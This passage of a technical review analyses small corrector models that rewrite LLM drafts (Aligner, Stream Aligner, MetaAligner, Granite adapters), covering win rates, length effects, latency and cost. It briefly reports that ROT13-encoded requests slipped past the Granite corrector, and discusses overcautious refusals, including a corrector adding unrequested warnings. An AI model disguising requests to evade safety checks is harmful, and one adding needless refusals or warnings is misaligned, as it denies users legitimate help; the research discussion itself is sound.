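P(next token) ∝ P_large(next token) · P_small(next token).

Suppose the large model is about to begin its answer with "Sure" (60%) or "Sorry" (40%), and the small model gives these words 10% and 90%. The combined system multiplies the two models' probabilities for each word, getting 0.06 and 0.36, so it writes "Sorry" about 86% of the time. This requires the large model's probabilities at every step.

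Model providers that share these probabilities return them as logarithms, but the newest closed models often don't return them at all. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support log probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says developers must stop requesting them unless they turn reasoning off, which is impossible with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Three other GPT-6 models can run without reasoning, so they may still return some log probabilities.

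Earlier OpenAI models did not return log probabilities reliably. Users in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reported that they could get the log probability of the chosen token from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but that requests for two or more alternatives often caused a server error.

Google has offered log probabilities for some Gemini models but not others. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced them for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service. Later, a user in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* posted an error message saying that Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro did not support them. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log probabilities, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. For Claude, Anthropic's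 *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a guide to using its models through OpenAI's software, lists the log probability field as always empty.

A corrector avoids this problem, but so do other methods that work with text alone. A developer can rewrite the question before sending it to the closed model, or train a separate model to steer the closed one, as in *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025). The simplest option is to ask the closed model to revise its own answer. Ji and colleagues tried two versions of this with GPT-4. The table gives net win rates, which are wins over the original draft minus losses, as a share of all comparisons.

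| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 revises its answer according to written principles | +20.0% | +9.7% |
| GPT-4 criticises its answer, then revises it | +26.6% | +15.3% |
| Aligner-7B corrects the answer | +17.5% | +26.9% |

Ji and colleagues conclude that Aligner is better when helpfulness and harmlessness both count. For GPT-4, however, it was clearly better only on harmlessness. Someone who mainly wanted more helpful answers would have done better to ask GPT-4 for a second attempt, which doesn't require training a corrector.

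### Drafts that the corrector has not seen before

Aligner's training drafts all came from open models, and drafts from GPT-4 and Claude 2 can look very different. Asked how to traumatise a person without being arrested, Alpaca-7B suggested slapping, biting and kicking, and the corrector replaced the list with advice to talk to the person respectfully. But when GPT-4 was asked for brothels in Tokyo that admit foreigners, it wrote only "Sorry, but I can't assist with that", which contains no bad advice for a corrector to remove.

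Aligner-13B expanded GPT-4's seven-word refusal into a paragraph. The paragraph still refused, but also warned against sex with minors, which the user had not mentioned, and suggested meeting people at local events. It is debatable whether the longer answer is more helpful.

In another example, a user asked for a clever way to insult someone's intelligence. GPT-4 offered one mild line, "You certainly have an interesting perspective", and then recommended being respectful. Aligner-7B no longer offered the line as an insult and kept the recommendation, which made the answer safer but less responsive.

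#### Longer answers

Correction typically lengthened the closed models' answers. The table shows the average length of their answers before and after correction, and the gains from Aligner-7B. It includes Llama2-70B-Chat, an open model, for contrast. The gains are averages over BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, two sets of provocative questions.

| Generator | Draft length | Corrected length | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
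|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 26.49 | 89.70 | +63.9% | +36.2% |
| GPT-4 | 79.82 | 128.39 | +17.5% | +26.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.14 | 91.88 | +8.9% | +8.2% |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | 285.80 | 210.41 | −0.7% | +3.3% |

Much of what the corrector changed was added text. On average, at least 38% of a corrected GPT-4 answer was new, as was at least 70% of a corrected Claude 2 answer. The generators whose answers grew most also gained most in helpfulness. Length can't fully explain the gains, though, because Alpaca-7B's answers gained 36.6% in helpfulness while their average length hardly changed.

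GPT-4 judged most of these comparisons, and a judge may prefer longer answers even when they are no better. Ji and colleagues reply that Aligner doesn't always lengthen answers, and that the average length fell for seven of the eleven generators. This is a fair defence of the results for open models, but it doesn't help much with the three closed ones, since the answers of all three became longer.

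Human judges also evaluated GPT-4's answers corrected by Aligner-2B in a double-blind test. Their net win rates were 14.0% for helpfulness and 25.4% for harmlessness, close to the 12.5% and 29.2% obtained with GPT-4 as the judge. The gains are therefore unlikely to be due to quirks in how GPT-4 judges answers. However, people may also prefer long answers, and the published human test doesn't include Claude 2, whose answers lengthened most.

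AlpacaEval, a general test of instruction following, provides better evidence because its score adjusts for response length. Aligner-2B raised GPT-4 Turbo's adjusted win rate from 55.0% to 58.3%, so some of the improvement seems to be real, though modest.

A corrector that mostly fills out short replies may help current closed models less. OpenAI, for example, describes GPT-6 Astra as tending toward detailed, formatted answers. Long drafts may also exceed the corrector's token limit. Ji and colleagues trained Aligner with a limit of 2,048 tokens. If the question, draft and correction must all fit within that limit, and the correction is as long as the draft, the draft can have at most about 1,000 tokens.

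#### Two averages for the same corrector

The abstract of the Aligner paper reports an average gain of 68.9% in helpfulness for Aligner-7B, while the main text gives 21.9%. The two figures come from different datasets. The 68.9% figure is the mean of 82.5% on E-Dialogue, which tests empathy, and 55.2% on DialogSum, a set of dialogues with summaries. The 21.9% figure is the mean of 27.6% on BeaverTails and 16.1% on HarmfulQA.

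GPT-4's average gain is almost the same on both pairs of datasets, at 17.0% on the first and 17.5% on the second. But the first average combines a gain of 27.7% in empathy with one of only 6.2% on DialogSum. The 68.9% is therefore a poor guide to how much Aligner improves a strong closed model.

### How much of GPT-4's editing does the corrector pass on?

GPT-4 wrote about 43% of the corrections in Aligner's training data, human annotators wrote 27% and Llama2-70B-Chat wrote 7%. Aligner is a small model trained largely on GPT-4's work, yet it can improve GPT-4's answers. Ji and colleagues attribute this to correction being generally easier than generation. They also say that safety training made GPT-4 overly cautious, and that Aligner can add useful details to its cautious replies.

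The way the corrections were collected suggests a more specific explanation. GPT-4 received the question, the draft, a set of rules and a critique of how the draft broke them. It gets neither the rules nor a critique when a user asks a question. Aligner could therefore learn an editing policy that GPT-4 can follow but doesn't apply to its own answers unless prompted to. This explanation fits the finding that GPT-4 could also improve its answers by criticising them.

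Still, Aligner added a great deal of new information, even though GPT-4 was instructed to change as little as possible and add none. The example in GPT-4's prompt may have encouraged this, because it replaces tips for revenge with new advice about self-confidence. The human annotators may also be responsible, since they wrote a harmless answer first and then a correction meant to be helpful as well. Training one corrector on GPT-4's corrections and another on the human ones would show where the additions came from.

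Results on other tasks suggest that Aligner adds little knowledge to GPT-4's answers. With Aligner-7B, GPT-4 gained 0.11% on MATH and lost 1.2% on TruthfulQA, a test of common false beliefs. Weaker generators benefited more. Llama2-7B-Chat gained 12.83% on MATH, and the average gain on TruthfulQA over all eleven models was 4.0%.

The tiny change on MATH is encouraging because a 7-billion-parameter model that solved the problems again from its own knowledge would probably have lowered GPT-4's score a lot. Aligner must therefore have left nearly all of GPT-4's results alone. Ji and colleagues similarly suggest that it tends to copy when a task is unfamiliar. But we can't tell from the net change how many right answers Aligner spoiled, since it could have offset them by correcting wrong ones.

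### One corrector for many generators, or one for each

Training a single corrector for all generators takes much less compute than training a new one for each. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) interprets the results of Welleck and colleagues as showing that correction transfers even to stronger generators. But when Welleck and colleagues tested their corrector on GPT-3 Instruct, they had it revise only wrong drafts, whereas LMCor had to determine what to change and made PaLM-540B's answers worse. The ability to fix mistakes may therefore transfer better than the ability to tell when a fix is needed.

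How much Aligner improves a draft probably depends at least as much on the draft's room for improvement as on whether the corrector has seen similar drafts. Llama2-7B-Chat wrote some of the training drafts, but correction made its answers on HarmfulQA less helpful, with a net win rate of −5.7%. GPT-4's drafts were unfamiliar to the corrector, yet correction made them more helpful, with a net win rate of 16.3%.

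A reasonable compromise is to start with a shared corrector and train it a little further on drafts from the closed model. Collecting the drafts is cheap. OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.1 Sol, so drafts for 10,000 questions would cost $42 if each question is 100 tokens and each answer is 400, or more if the model reasons before answering.

Corrections cost far more. Ji and colleagues paid their annotators roughly $8.50 an hour, so 10,000 corrections would cost about $7,000 if each took five minutes. Identity pairs, which guard against over-correction, cost less because someone only has to confirm that the draft is good.

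A corrector tuned to one closed model also has a limited life. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 is due to shut down in December 2026, and OpenAI normally promises only six months' notice. Some model names don't refer to a fixed version. OpenAI regularly replaces the model behind "chat-latest", so the drafts can change even when the developer's code doesn't. A developer who uses a fixed version can at least test the corrector on the new model's drafts before switching.

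### Size and delay

A small corrector may be enough for some purposes. The table shows GPT-4's gains with correctors of three sizes, again averaged over the two sets of provocative questions.

| Corrector | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Aligner-2B | +10.3% | +28.9% |
| Aligner-7B | +17.5% | +26.9% |
| Aligner-13B | +29.5% | +22.6% |

The smallest corrector produced the largest gain in harmlessness, while helpfulness rose with corrector size. This fits the idea that adding useful content takes more knowledge than removing or softening a harmful passage. However, the correctors differed in more than size, because the 2B corrector was trained from Gemma and the other two from Llama2.

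Size also affects delay. The corrector has to wait for the whole draft before it writes the first word of its own answer. Let s be the wait before the generator's first token, n the number of tokens in the draft and g the generator's speed in tokens per second. Let r be the time the corrector takes to read its input, m the length of the corrected answer and c the corrector's speed. The user then sees the last word after

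s + n/g + r + m/c

seconds, and the first word after roughly s + n/g + r.

In an invented example, the generator starts after half a second and writes a 400-token draft at 100 tokens per second. The corrector reads its input in 0.1 seconds. A 7B corrector writes 100 tokens per second and a 2B corrector writes 300.

| Arrangement | First word | Last word |
|---|---|---|
| Draft shown directly | 0.5 s | 4.5 s |
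| 7B corrector, answer of equal length | 4.6 s | 8.6 s |
| 7B corrector, answer 61% longer | 4.6 s | 11.0 s |
| 2B corrector, answer of equal length | 4.6 s | 5.9 s |
| 7B corrector, generator ten times as fast | 1.0 s | 5.0 s |

The third row uses the average growth of GPT-4's answers. A smaller corrector finishes much sooner, but the user still waits 4.6 seconds for the first word instead of half a second. Correcting one sentence at a time, as some later systems do, would shorten that wait.

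Ji and colleagues found that Aligner takes about as long to run as a Llama2-Chat model of the same size, and they consider the extra time tolerable. Whether it is tolerable depends on how fast the generator is. OpenAI has introduced a service that ran GPT-5.6 Sol up to 14 times as fast as usual, and behind a generator that fast, the corrector would account for most of the delay. If a closed model reasons for half a minute before answering, a corrector that adds four seconds hardly matters.

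Small closed models have also weakened the cost argument for a private corrector. GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Without reasoning, it could read a 100-token question and a 400-token draft and write a new 400-token answer for about a fortieth of a cent. Having GPT-6.1 Sol revise its own answer would cost half a cent. A private corrector may therefore save very little compared with sending the draft to Luna with good instructions. The corrector would need to give better corrections, or the developer would need another reason to keep the second step in-house.

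### Correcting every answer or only some

Aligner processes every draft, so it has to recognise the good ones and copy them. The alternative is to put a check before the corrector that passes on only the drafts that seem to need work.

Suppose 95% of a closed model's drafts are acceptable, and the corrector keeps 97% of those acceptable and repairs 60% of the rest. If it processes every draft, 95.2% of the final answers are acceptable, which is almost no improvement. Suppose instead that it processes only drafts flagged by a check that catches 80% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. Then 97.3% of the final answers are acceptable, and the corrector processes fewer than 9% of the drafts.

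This estimate is somewhat optimistic. It assumes that the corrector spoils only 3% of the good drafts that the check flags, but the corrector is probably more likely to spoil these than other good drafts. The check also has to process the draft before the user sees it, so the first word may arrive late even when the corrector never runs.

Many providers already check for harmful answers and replace them with a refusal. Ji and colleagues object that such filters sometimes throw away the safe parts of an answer too. Sending the flagged answer to a corrector could preserve those parts. But much of Aligner's benefit for closed models seems to come from expanding short replies, and a check for harm would let GPT-4's seven-word refusal through unchanged. To get this benefit, a developer needs a different check, perhaps one for refusals.

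Errors of fact or reasoning are harder to catch. The generator's uncertainty could serve as a rough signal, but log probabilities are often unavailable for the newest closed models. The developer could instead request several drafts and run the corrector only when the drafts disagree. Having several drafts also helped LMCor with PaLM-540B. But paying for several drafts per question could easily cost more than running the corrector.

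### Keeping the corrector or training the generator

If the generator's weights are available, a developer can use the corrector to produce training data and then remove it, which also removes the delay. Ji and colleagues tested this with open models. They took the questions from Aligner's training set, had Alpaca-7B answer them and let Aligner correct the answers. Then they trained three models on the results in up to three ways:

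- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to write the corrected answer when it sees only the question.
- RLHF first trains a scoring model to prefer the corrected answer to the draft, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the generator's scores.
- DPO trains the generator on the same preferences directly, without a scoring model.

The table shows the gains averaged over the two sets of provocative questions. Aligner-13B corrected the 70B model's outputs, and Aligner-7B corrected those of the other models.

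| Model and method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, fine-tuning | +14.0% | +63.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, RLHF | −38.9% | +62.6% |
| Alpaca-7B, DPO | −51.3% | +57.1% |
| Alpaca2-13B, fine-tuning | +28.4% | +59.6% |
| Alpaca2-13B, RLHF | +21.6% | +43.9% |
| Alpaca2-13B, DPO | −9.6% | +68.4% |
| Alpaca2-70B, fine-tuning | +8.2% | +61.6% |

All seven models became much less harmful, but three also became less helpful. Ji and colleagues attribute the drop in helpfulness to cautious answers with little information, and note that simple refusals are an easy way to improve safety. Only fine-tuning improved both measures every time.

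Correcting Alpaca-7B's answers directly with Aligner-7B raised helpfulness by 36.6% and harmlessness by 58.9%. Fine-tuning Alpaca-7B on corrected answers instead raised harmlessness slightly more, but helpfulness less than half as much. The gap in helpfulness is what one would expect if correcting is easier than answering, because the fine-tuned model has to produce the improved answer without a draft.

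The larger models might have gained more from corrections of their own answers. The 70B model learned from corrected drafts by Alpaca-7B, so Aligner could not preserve information that only the larger model's answers would have contained. When Ji and colleagues repeatedly corrected a model's answers and trained the model on the corrections, harmlessness kept improving but helpfulness declined.

With a closed model, this approach depends on the developer offering a training service. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. Organisations that had never used it have been unable to start since May 2026, and OpenAI will stop accepting new training jobs from active existing customers on 6 January 2027.

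## Later Aligner-style correctors: by sentence, by objective and by type of harm

Aligner corrects a finished answer, always to make it more helpful and harmless. Later correctors of the same kind change how much text they correct at a time, or what counts as an improvement. Both changes affect how much of the draft the corrector can copy.

### Stream Aligner: one sentence at a time

If a generator makes a mistake early in a maths solution, most of what follows is likely to be wrong too. A corrector that sees only the finished draft then has to rewrite nearly all of it, which is close to solving the problem itself. Lou, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Stream Aligner*, describe a corrector that can step in before the mistake spreads. It works in a loop:

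1. The generator reads the question and the answer so far, and writes the next sentence.
2. The corrector reads the question, the answer so far and the new sentence, and writes its own version of that sentence.
3. The corrector's version joins the answer in place of the generator's, and the loop returns to step 1.

The loop ends when the corrector returns nothing or the answer reaches its maximum length. Every sentence of the final answer therefore comes from the corrector, but the generator drafts each one as a continuation of corrected text. The loss is the usual one for a corrector, applied to a single sentence:

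−log P(improved sentence | question, answer so far, draft sentence).

Lou and colleagues built the training pairs from about 22,500 questions on helpfulness and harmlessness and 3,504 maths problems. Five open models, from Alpaca-7B to Llama3-70B-Instruct, wrote the draft sentences. GPT-4 and two large open models revised them, with instructions to "Rewrite the bad, improve the neutral, and keep the good." Sentences they kept became identity pairs. Stream Aligner therefore learns copying and correcting together, whereas Aligner trains on identity pairs first.

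One problem in the training set is to find the remainder when the base-12 number 1531 is divided by 8. The generator sensibly converted the number to base 10 but got 2,989. The correction copies the beginning of that sentence, then works out each term and reaches the correct value, 2,485. Both numbers leave a remainder of 5, so a test based only on final answers would not have counted this repair as an improvement.

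#### Results round by round

In the main test of helpfulness and harmlessness, a 2-billion-parameter Stream Aligner corrected Llama2-70B-Chat's answers, and GPT-4 compared the results with the model's uncorrected answers. The table shows net win rates after different numbers of rounds.

| Rounds | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +63.2% | −29.2% |
| 3 | +76.1% | +9.7% |
| 5 | +62.7% | −13.0% |
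| 7 | +41.2% | +36.0% |
| 10 | +9.9% | +22.2% |
| Aligner, whole answer | +21.3% | +7.2% |

The gains of 41.2% and 36.0% reported in the abstract come from round 7 alone. Harmlessness was highest in that round and negative in six of the seven rounds before it. By round 10, the gain in helpfulness was less than half of Aligner's. Lou and colleagues attribute the decline to answers becoming too wordy. Brevity may also have contributed to the high scores in the early rounds, because an answer that stops after a few rounds is short and GPT-4 was instructed to watch for redundant text.

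The harmlessness figures vary so much that chance probably explains part of the variation. Nearly all of them equal fractions with small denominators, such as 9/25 for 36.0% and 3/31 for 9.7%, so each may come from a few dozen comparisons, even though the test set had 700 questions. With 25 comparisons, chance could easily move a figure by 20 points. The results suggest that correcting by sentence can work better than correcting whole answers, but they don't support a precise estimate of the difference.

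#### Does the corrector's own ability matter less?

Lou and colleagues argue that their method depends less on the corrector's size because it draws out knowledge the generator already has. Their maths results give this some support. Before correction, Llama3-8B-Instruct solved 13.75% of the problems and Llama3-70B-Instruct solved 47.14%.

| Generator | Corrector | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
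| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 2B | 6.1 points |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 8B | 11.3 points |
| Llama3-70B-Instruct | 8B | 3.5 points |
| Llama3-70B-Instruct | 70B | 3.6 points |

With the 70B generator, a corrector nearly nine times as large brought almost no extra benefit after 15 rounds, though five more rounds raised its gain to 4.1 points. The best evidence for the claim is that a 2B Stream Aligner did about as well as a 70B Aligner with this generator.

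With the smaller generator, however, the 8B corrector produced nearly twice the gain of the 2B corrector but took about twice as long to run.

A bigger doubt comes from a variation in which the corrector takes over after a set number of rounds and writes the rest of the answer alone. After one round, the 2B corrector had a net win rate of 40.5% in helpfulness against Llama2-70B-Chat. Lou and colleagues found that this version also beat the generator on maths after one round. If the corrector can write most of a better answer without further drafts, its own ability must be contributing a lot.

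The corrector's training may be part of the explanation, since GPT-4 and other strong models wrote the corrections it learned from. But training the generator on the same questions was much less effective. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of Llama3-8B-Instruct by 0.5 points and DPO raised it by 0.3, while Stream Aligner raised it by 5.8. The loop therefore seems useful, but the claim that it makes the corrector's ability less important holds mainly for a strong generator.

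Returning each sentence to the generator can also spread the corrector's mistakes. Suppose a solution has ten sentences, and one wrong sentence ruins it. If the generator gets each sentence right 95% of the time, about 60% of its solutions are right. A corrector that repairs half of the wrong sentences and leaves 99% of the right ones unchanged raises this to 70%. If it leaves only 97% unchanged, the figure falls to 58%, which is worse than having no corrector. The generator might sometimes recover from a bad sentence, but a corrector that acts ten times per answer has to copy correct sentences very reliably.

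#### The need to continue from a prefix

Stream Aligner doesn't need the generator's weights or token probabilities, but the generator must be able to continue an answer from a supplied beginning, called a prefix. Any open model can do this, but a closed model can do it only if its provider's interface accepts prefixes. Lou and colleagues tested only open generators.

A developer could instead put the corrected text in the question and ask the closed model to continue. But the model may restart the answer, comment on the text or change its style, and the corrector was not trained on such sentences. A model that reasons before it answers may also repeat its reasoning for every sentence.

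Correcting sentence by sentence also costs more. For a 100-token question and an answer of 16 sentences with 25 tokens each, the developer has to send the question and the answer so far 16 times, which comes to 4,600 input tokens instead of 100. At OpenAI's prices for GPT-6.1 Sol, this raises the generator's cost from about 0.4 cents to 1.3 cents, before any discount for repeated input or any charge for repeated reasoning.

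In return, the user can start reading after the first corrected sentence. Lou and colleagues found that the first token took ten times as long to arrive with Aligner. With a closed model, this shorter wait will often matter less than the fact that Aligner needs only a finished draft.

### MetaAligner: stating the objective

Aligner's objectives are fixed in training, so a developer who wants funnier or more concise answers needs another corrector. *MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) puts the objectives in the prompt instead. Its corrector receives the question, the draft and a list of objectives in plain words, such as "The response should be cheerful and amusing." The prompt also asks for an answer either "better" than the draft on those objectives or "equal" to it.

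#### Rebuilding the pairs

The training data starts with two answers to the same question and a verdict on which is better for each objective. The same answer can win on one objective and lose on another. In one case, a user asks which Asian country the assistant likes. One answer recommends Kolkata or perhaps Xi'an, and the other recommends Thailand and Japan for their culture and history. Scoring models rated them as follows:

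| Objective | Kolkata answer | Thailand answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Harmlessness | 2.15 | 2.17 |
| Humour | 0.43 | 0.29 |

From this, the method makes two draft–correction pairs. When the prompt lists helpfulness and harmlessness, the Kolkata answer is the draft and the Thailand answer is the target, and when it lists humour, the two answers swap roles. A tie on some objective would produce a third pair, with the word "equal" in the prompt. The method also shuffles the objectives within each list, so the corrector sees many orders and combinations.

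This gets more training examples out of each verdict, but the two answers here show how rough those examples can be. Neither answer is a joke, and neither is harmful. The method keeps only the direction of a preference, so a difference of 0.02 in harmlessness counts as much as a large one. The two answers also share very little wording, so the residual is almost a whole answer. Unlike self-corrective learning, MetaAligner doesn't favour targets that resemble the draft.

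#### Equal answers do not teach copying

Training has three phases. The first is an identity warm-up like Aligner's, using a random sample of the "equal" examples with each target replaced by the draft. In the second phase, the corrector trains on the "equal" examples with their original targets, so it has to turn one answer into a different answer of the same quality. The third phase uses only the "better" examples.

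Only the warm-up phase trains MetaAligner to return a draft unchanged. The second phase uses the same kind of prompt but trains it to write something different. The warm-up prompts also use the word "equal", while a user who wants an improvement asks for "better", and no training example pairs "better" with an unchanged draft. MetaAligner may therefore tend to over-correct good drafts.

Yang and colleagues removed each of the first two phases from a 7B corrector. They measured the average win rate on HH-RLHF (a set of conversations) and UltraFeedback (a broader set of instructions). A win means GPT-4 preferred the corrected answer to the dataset's reference answer.

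| Training | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| All three phases | 80.8% | 49.8% |
| No identity warm-up | 80.0% | 49.3% |
| No training on equal answers | 77.3% | 46.3% |

The second phase added about 3.5 points, and the warm-up added less than one. Practice at rewriting an answer without making it worse seems useful in itself. The test doesn't count how often the corrector spoiled a good draft, so copying may matter more than the warm-up's small effect suggests.

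#### Size still matters

Yang and colleagues trained correctors with 1.1, 7 and 13 billion parameters and applied them to ten generators, including the closed models GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet. The table shows how much correction raised the win rate against the reference answers, averaged over UltraFeedback's four objectives: following instructions, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. These gains aren't comparable with Aligner's, which are net win rates against the draft.

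| Generator | 1.1B corrector | 7B corrector | 13B corrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | +11.9 points | +38.9 points | +47.0 points |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | +13.1 points | +26.6 points | +37.2 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +3.7 points | +25.7 points | +35.3 points |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +3.3 points | +21.0 points | +36.4 points |

The smallest corrector helped the closed models only slightly, and on HH-RLHF it lowered the harmlessness of Claude 3 Sonnet's answers by 3.8 points. The larger correctors did much better, as one would expect when the target is a separate answer instead of an edit. Size isn't the only difference between them, since the smallest corrector started from TinyLlama and the others from Llama 2.

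The large gains for the closed models may also come partly from the correctors learning to produce answers that GPT-4 rates highly, since GPT-4 supplied the preferences in UltraFeedback and then judged the results.

Training a corrector on more objectives doesn't seem to make it worse at any one of them. Yang and colleagues trained a 7B version of Aligner only on UltraFeedback's instruction-following labels. When correcting outputs from Llama2-7B-Chat, this Aligner had a win rate of 52.4% on instruction following, compared with 51.3% for MetaAligner-7B. MetaAligner was 4 to 18 points ahead on the other three objectives.

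#### Objectives absent from training

Because the objectives are ordinary text, a user can describe a new one without retraining the corrector. Yang and colleagues tried six objectives with Llama2-70B-Chat as the generator: specific detail, factual accuracy, readability, fairness, avoiding repetition and conciseness. They added the descriptions to the prompt one at a time and tracked the win rate on every objective.

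The win rate on an objective generally rose sharply when the prompt included its description, so the corrector does seem to use the description. With the 7B corrector, the gains were 25.2 points for specific detail, 17.5 for readability and 14.5 for factual accuracy. Some of these gains were easier to achieve than they sound, because the corrector had trained on truthfulness, which is very close to factual accuracy. Adding fairness to the prompt also made answers less readable and less factual.

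Capacity mattered here too. The 1.1B corrector achieved little on most of the new objectives, while the 7B and 13B correctors had average win rates of 48.5% and 61.25% respectively. Following an unfamiliar instruction draws on the pretrained model's general ability, and a small corrector may have little of it even if it has learned one kind of edit well.

### The Granite aligners: narrowing the task to harm

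Some developers have instead given the corrector a narrower job. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (Azmat, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2-billion-parameter corrector built on IBM's Granite 3.2. The corrector first answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the draft is harmful, using one general definition of harm, and writes a correction only after "Yes". To leave a draft unchanged, it only has to output "No", much as an edit tagger only has to output an empty list of edits.

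Azmat and colleagues compared several correctors on drafts from three base models. A panel of three large language models judged which of two answers was free of harm, and a panel of three scoring models judged which was better overall. The table gives the share of comparisons on BeaverTails questions that the corrected answer won.

| Corrector | Language-model judges | Scoring models |
|---|---|---|
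| Granite aligner, 2B | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, with instructions only | 98.5% | 93.9% |
| Aligner, 7B | 95.0% | 92.9% |

This comparison probably favors the Granite aligner unfairly. A draft that it returns unchanged can't count as a win, so its win rate of 99.6% makes sense only if the count excludes those drafts. In a separate test on BeaverTails, it detected only 67% of the harmful answers.

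The missed cases show up in StrongREJECT, a test that rates answers to forbidden requests from 0 (safe) to 1 (very harmful). With Mistral 7B as the generator, the average score was 0.390 without a corrector, 0.142 with the Granite aligner and 0.026 with Aligner. When attackers disguised the requests to Mistral with simple codes such as ROT13, which shifts each letter by 13 places, the Granite aligner did not change the score.

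Agreement among the judges was also low. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.28 for the language models and 0.43 for the scoring models. These low values are less serious than they seem, because when almost every verdict goes the same way, chance agreement is already very high and a few disagreements can push alpha close to zero.

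#### Six small adapters and a router

In *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026) train separate correctors for profanity, sexual content, social bias, unethical behaviour, violence and general harm. Each corrector is an adapter, a small set of extra weights for the generator itself, Granite 3.3 with 2 or 8 billion parameters.

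The adapters use a method called LoRA. It leaves a weight matrix W₀ of the original model fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + AB.

If W₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With 16 columns in A and 16 rows in B, the adapter adds 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many. The adapter is small because it adjusts a model that is already capable, so its size doesn't measure the capacity that correction needs.

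After the generator writes a draft, another adapter, the router, classifies the draft by type of harm, and the matching corrector rewrites it. A special phrase switches each adapter on, and the adapter affects only the text after that phrase. The model can then reuse the calculations it made while writing the draft, so the wait for the corrector's first token stays constant as a conversation grows. The router picks only one type of harm, so it can't treat violence and obscenity in the same draft as two separate problems.

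Each training pair consists of an unsafe answer and a safe answer from existing datasets. As in MetaAligner, the safe answer doesn't have to be an edit of the unsafe one. In one pair, the unsafe answer begins to help the user manipulate someone, while the safe answer only offers to help and asks what the user wants to know.

#### The untrained models did about as well

Campbell and colleagues also gave the correction task to the original Granite models, which had ordinary instruction training but no adapter. Two judge models, with 70 and 24 billion parameters, compared each correction with the harmful draft. The table shows win rates averaged over the six types of harm. Each trained corrector was tested on its own type of harm, without the router, using questions from HarmfulQA and a similar set called SafeRLHF.

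| Test and model | Untrained, 70B judge | Trained, 70B judge | Untrained, 24B judge | Trained, 24B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF, 2B | 98.7% | 98.7% | 94.0% | 93.8% |
| SafeRLHF, 8B | 98.5% | 98.7% | 94.7% | 93.0% |
| HarmfulQA, 2B | 99.3% | 98.7% | 95.8% | 96.2% |
| HarmfulQA, 8B | 99.8% | 99.2% | 94.0% | 97.7% |

In these eight comparisons, the trained correctors won three, lost four and tied one. The complete system with the router did worse on SafeRLHF, where its average with the 2B model and the 70B judge was 91.3%, about seven points below the untrained model. The router probably sent some drafts to the wrong corrector. On this evidence, training the correctors brought no clear benefit.

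The most likely reason is that Granite could already correct harmful answers. Its developers had trained it to follow instructions, and the prompt was an instruction to remove the harm from a given answer. The choice of base model mattered more than the adapters. Mixtral 8x7B, a much larger model that also had no special training, averaged only 83.3% on SafeRLHF with the 70B judge.

The task was also very easy, because the draft was harmful and a polite refusal or an offer to help with something else could beat it. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on one dimension of harm may miss qualities such as relevance to the question. A corrector that kept the useful parts of a draft would get little extra credit.

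The judges' win rates may not reveal a difference between the trained and untrained models, even if there is one. When the untrained model already wins 99% of the time, a better corrector can gain at most one point. The one sizeable gain from training also appeared under only one judge. On general harm in HarmfulQA, training raised the 8B model's win rate from 86% to 96% under the 24B judge, but under the 70B judge the rate went from 100% to 99%. Some categories were probably tiny as well. The win rates for sexual content in HarmfulQA look like fractions of about 15 examples, so a single verdict would move them by about seven points.

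These explanations can all be true, since a capable model doing an easy task will get a top score on an undemanding test. To separate them, researchers could ask judges to choose directly between the trained and untrained corrections, and to consider whether each one answers the question. They could also give both correctors harmless drafts and count the needless changes. Training might help most on harmless drafts, because an instruction to remove harm may lead an untrained model to edit text that contains none.

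Developers can't add the adapters to a closed model, but they can have an untrained Granite 2B correct its drafts, and they should try that before paying for thousands of corrections.

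## Correcting reasoning: finding the error and repairing it

Harm is usually visible in the text of an answer, which may be why an untrained Granite model could remove it. But a wrong step in reasoning often looks just like a right one.

Kumar and colleagues give an example from MATH in which the task is to find the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. The draft correctly reduced the product to 4 · 6 · 8 = 192, but then gave the remainder as 1 instead of 3. The repair changes only a few tokens, but the wording shows no sign of the mistake, so a corrector has to redo the division to find it. If it has to redo every step, it does about as much work as the generator did, and the case for a small corrector becomes much weaker.

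### When correction lowers accuracy

A corrector that can't reliably tell right answers from wrong ones will spoil some of the right ones. Suppose a generator gets 80 of 100 problems right, and a corrector fixes 30% of the wrong answers and spoils 10% of the right ones. It fixes 6 and spoils 8, so accuracy falls from 80% to 78%, even though the corrector is three times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

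With p again for the share of drafts that are right and r for the share of wrong ones fixed, correction raises accuracy only if the share of right drafts spoiled, s, is small enough:

s < r·(1 − p)/p.

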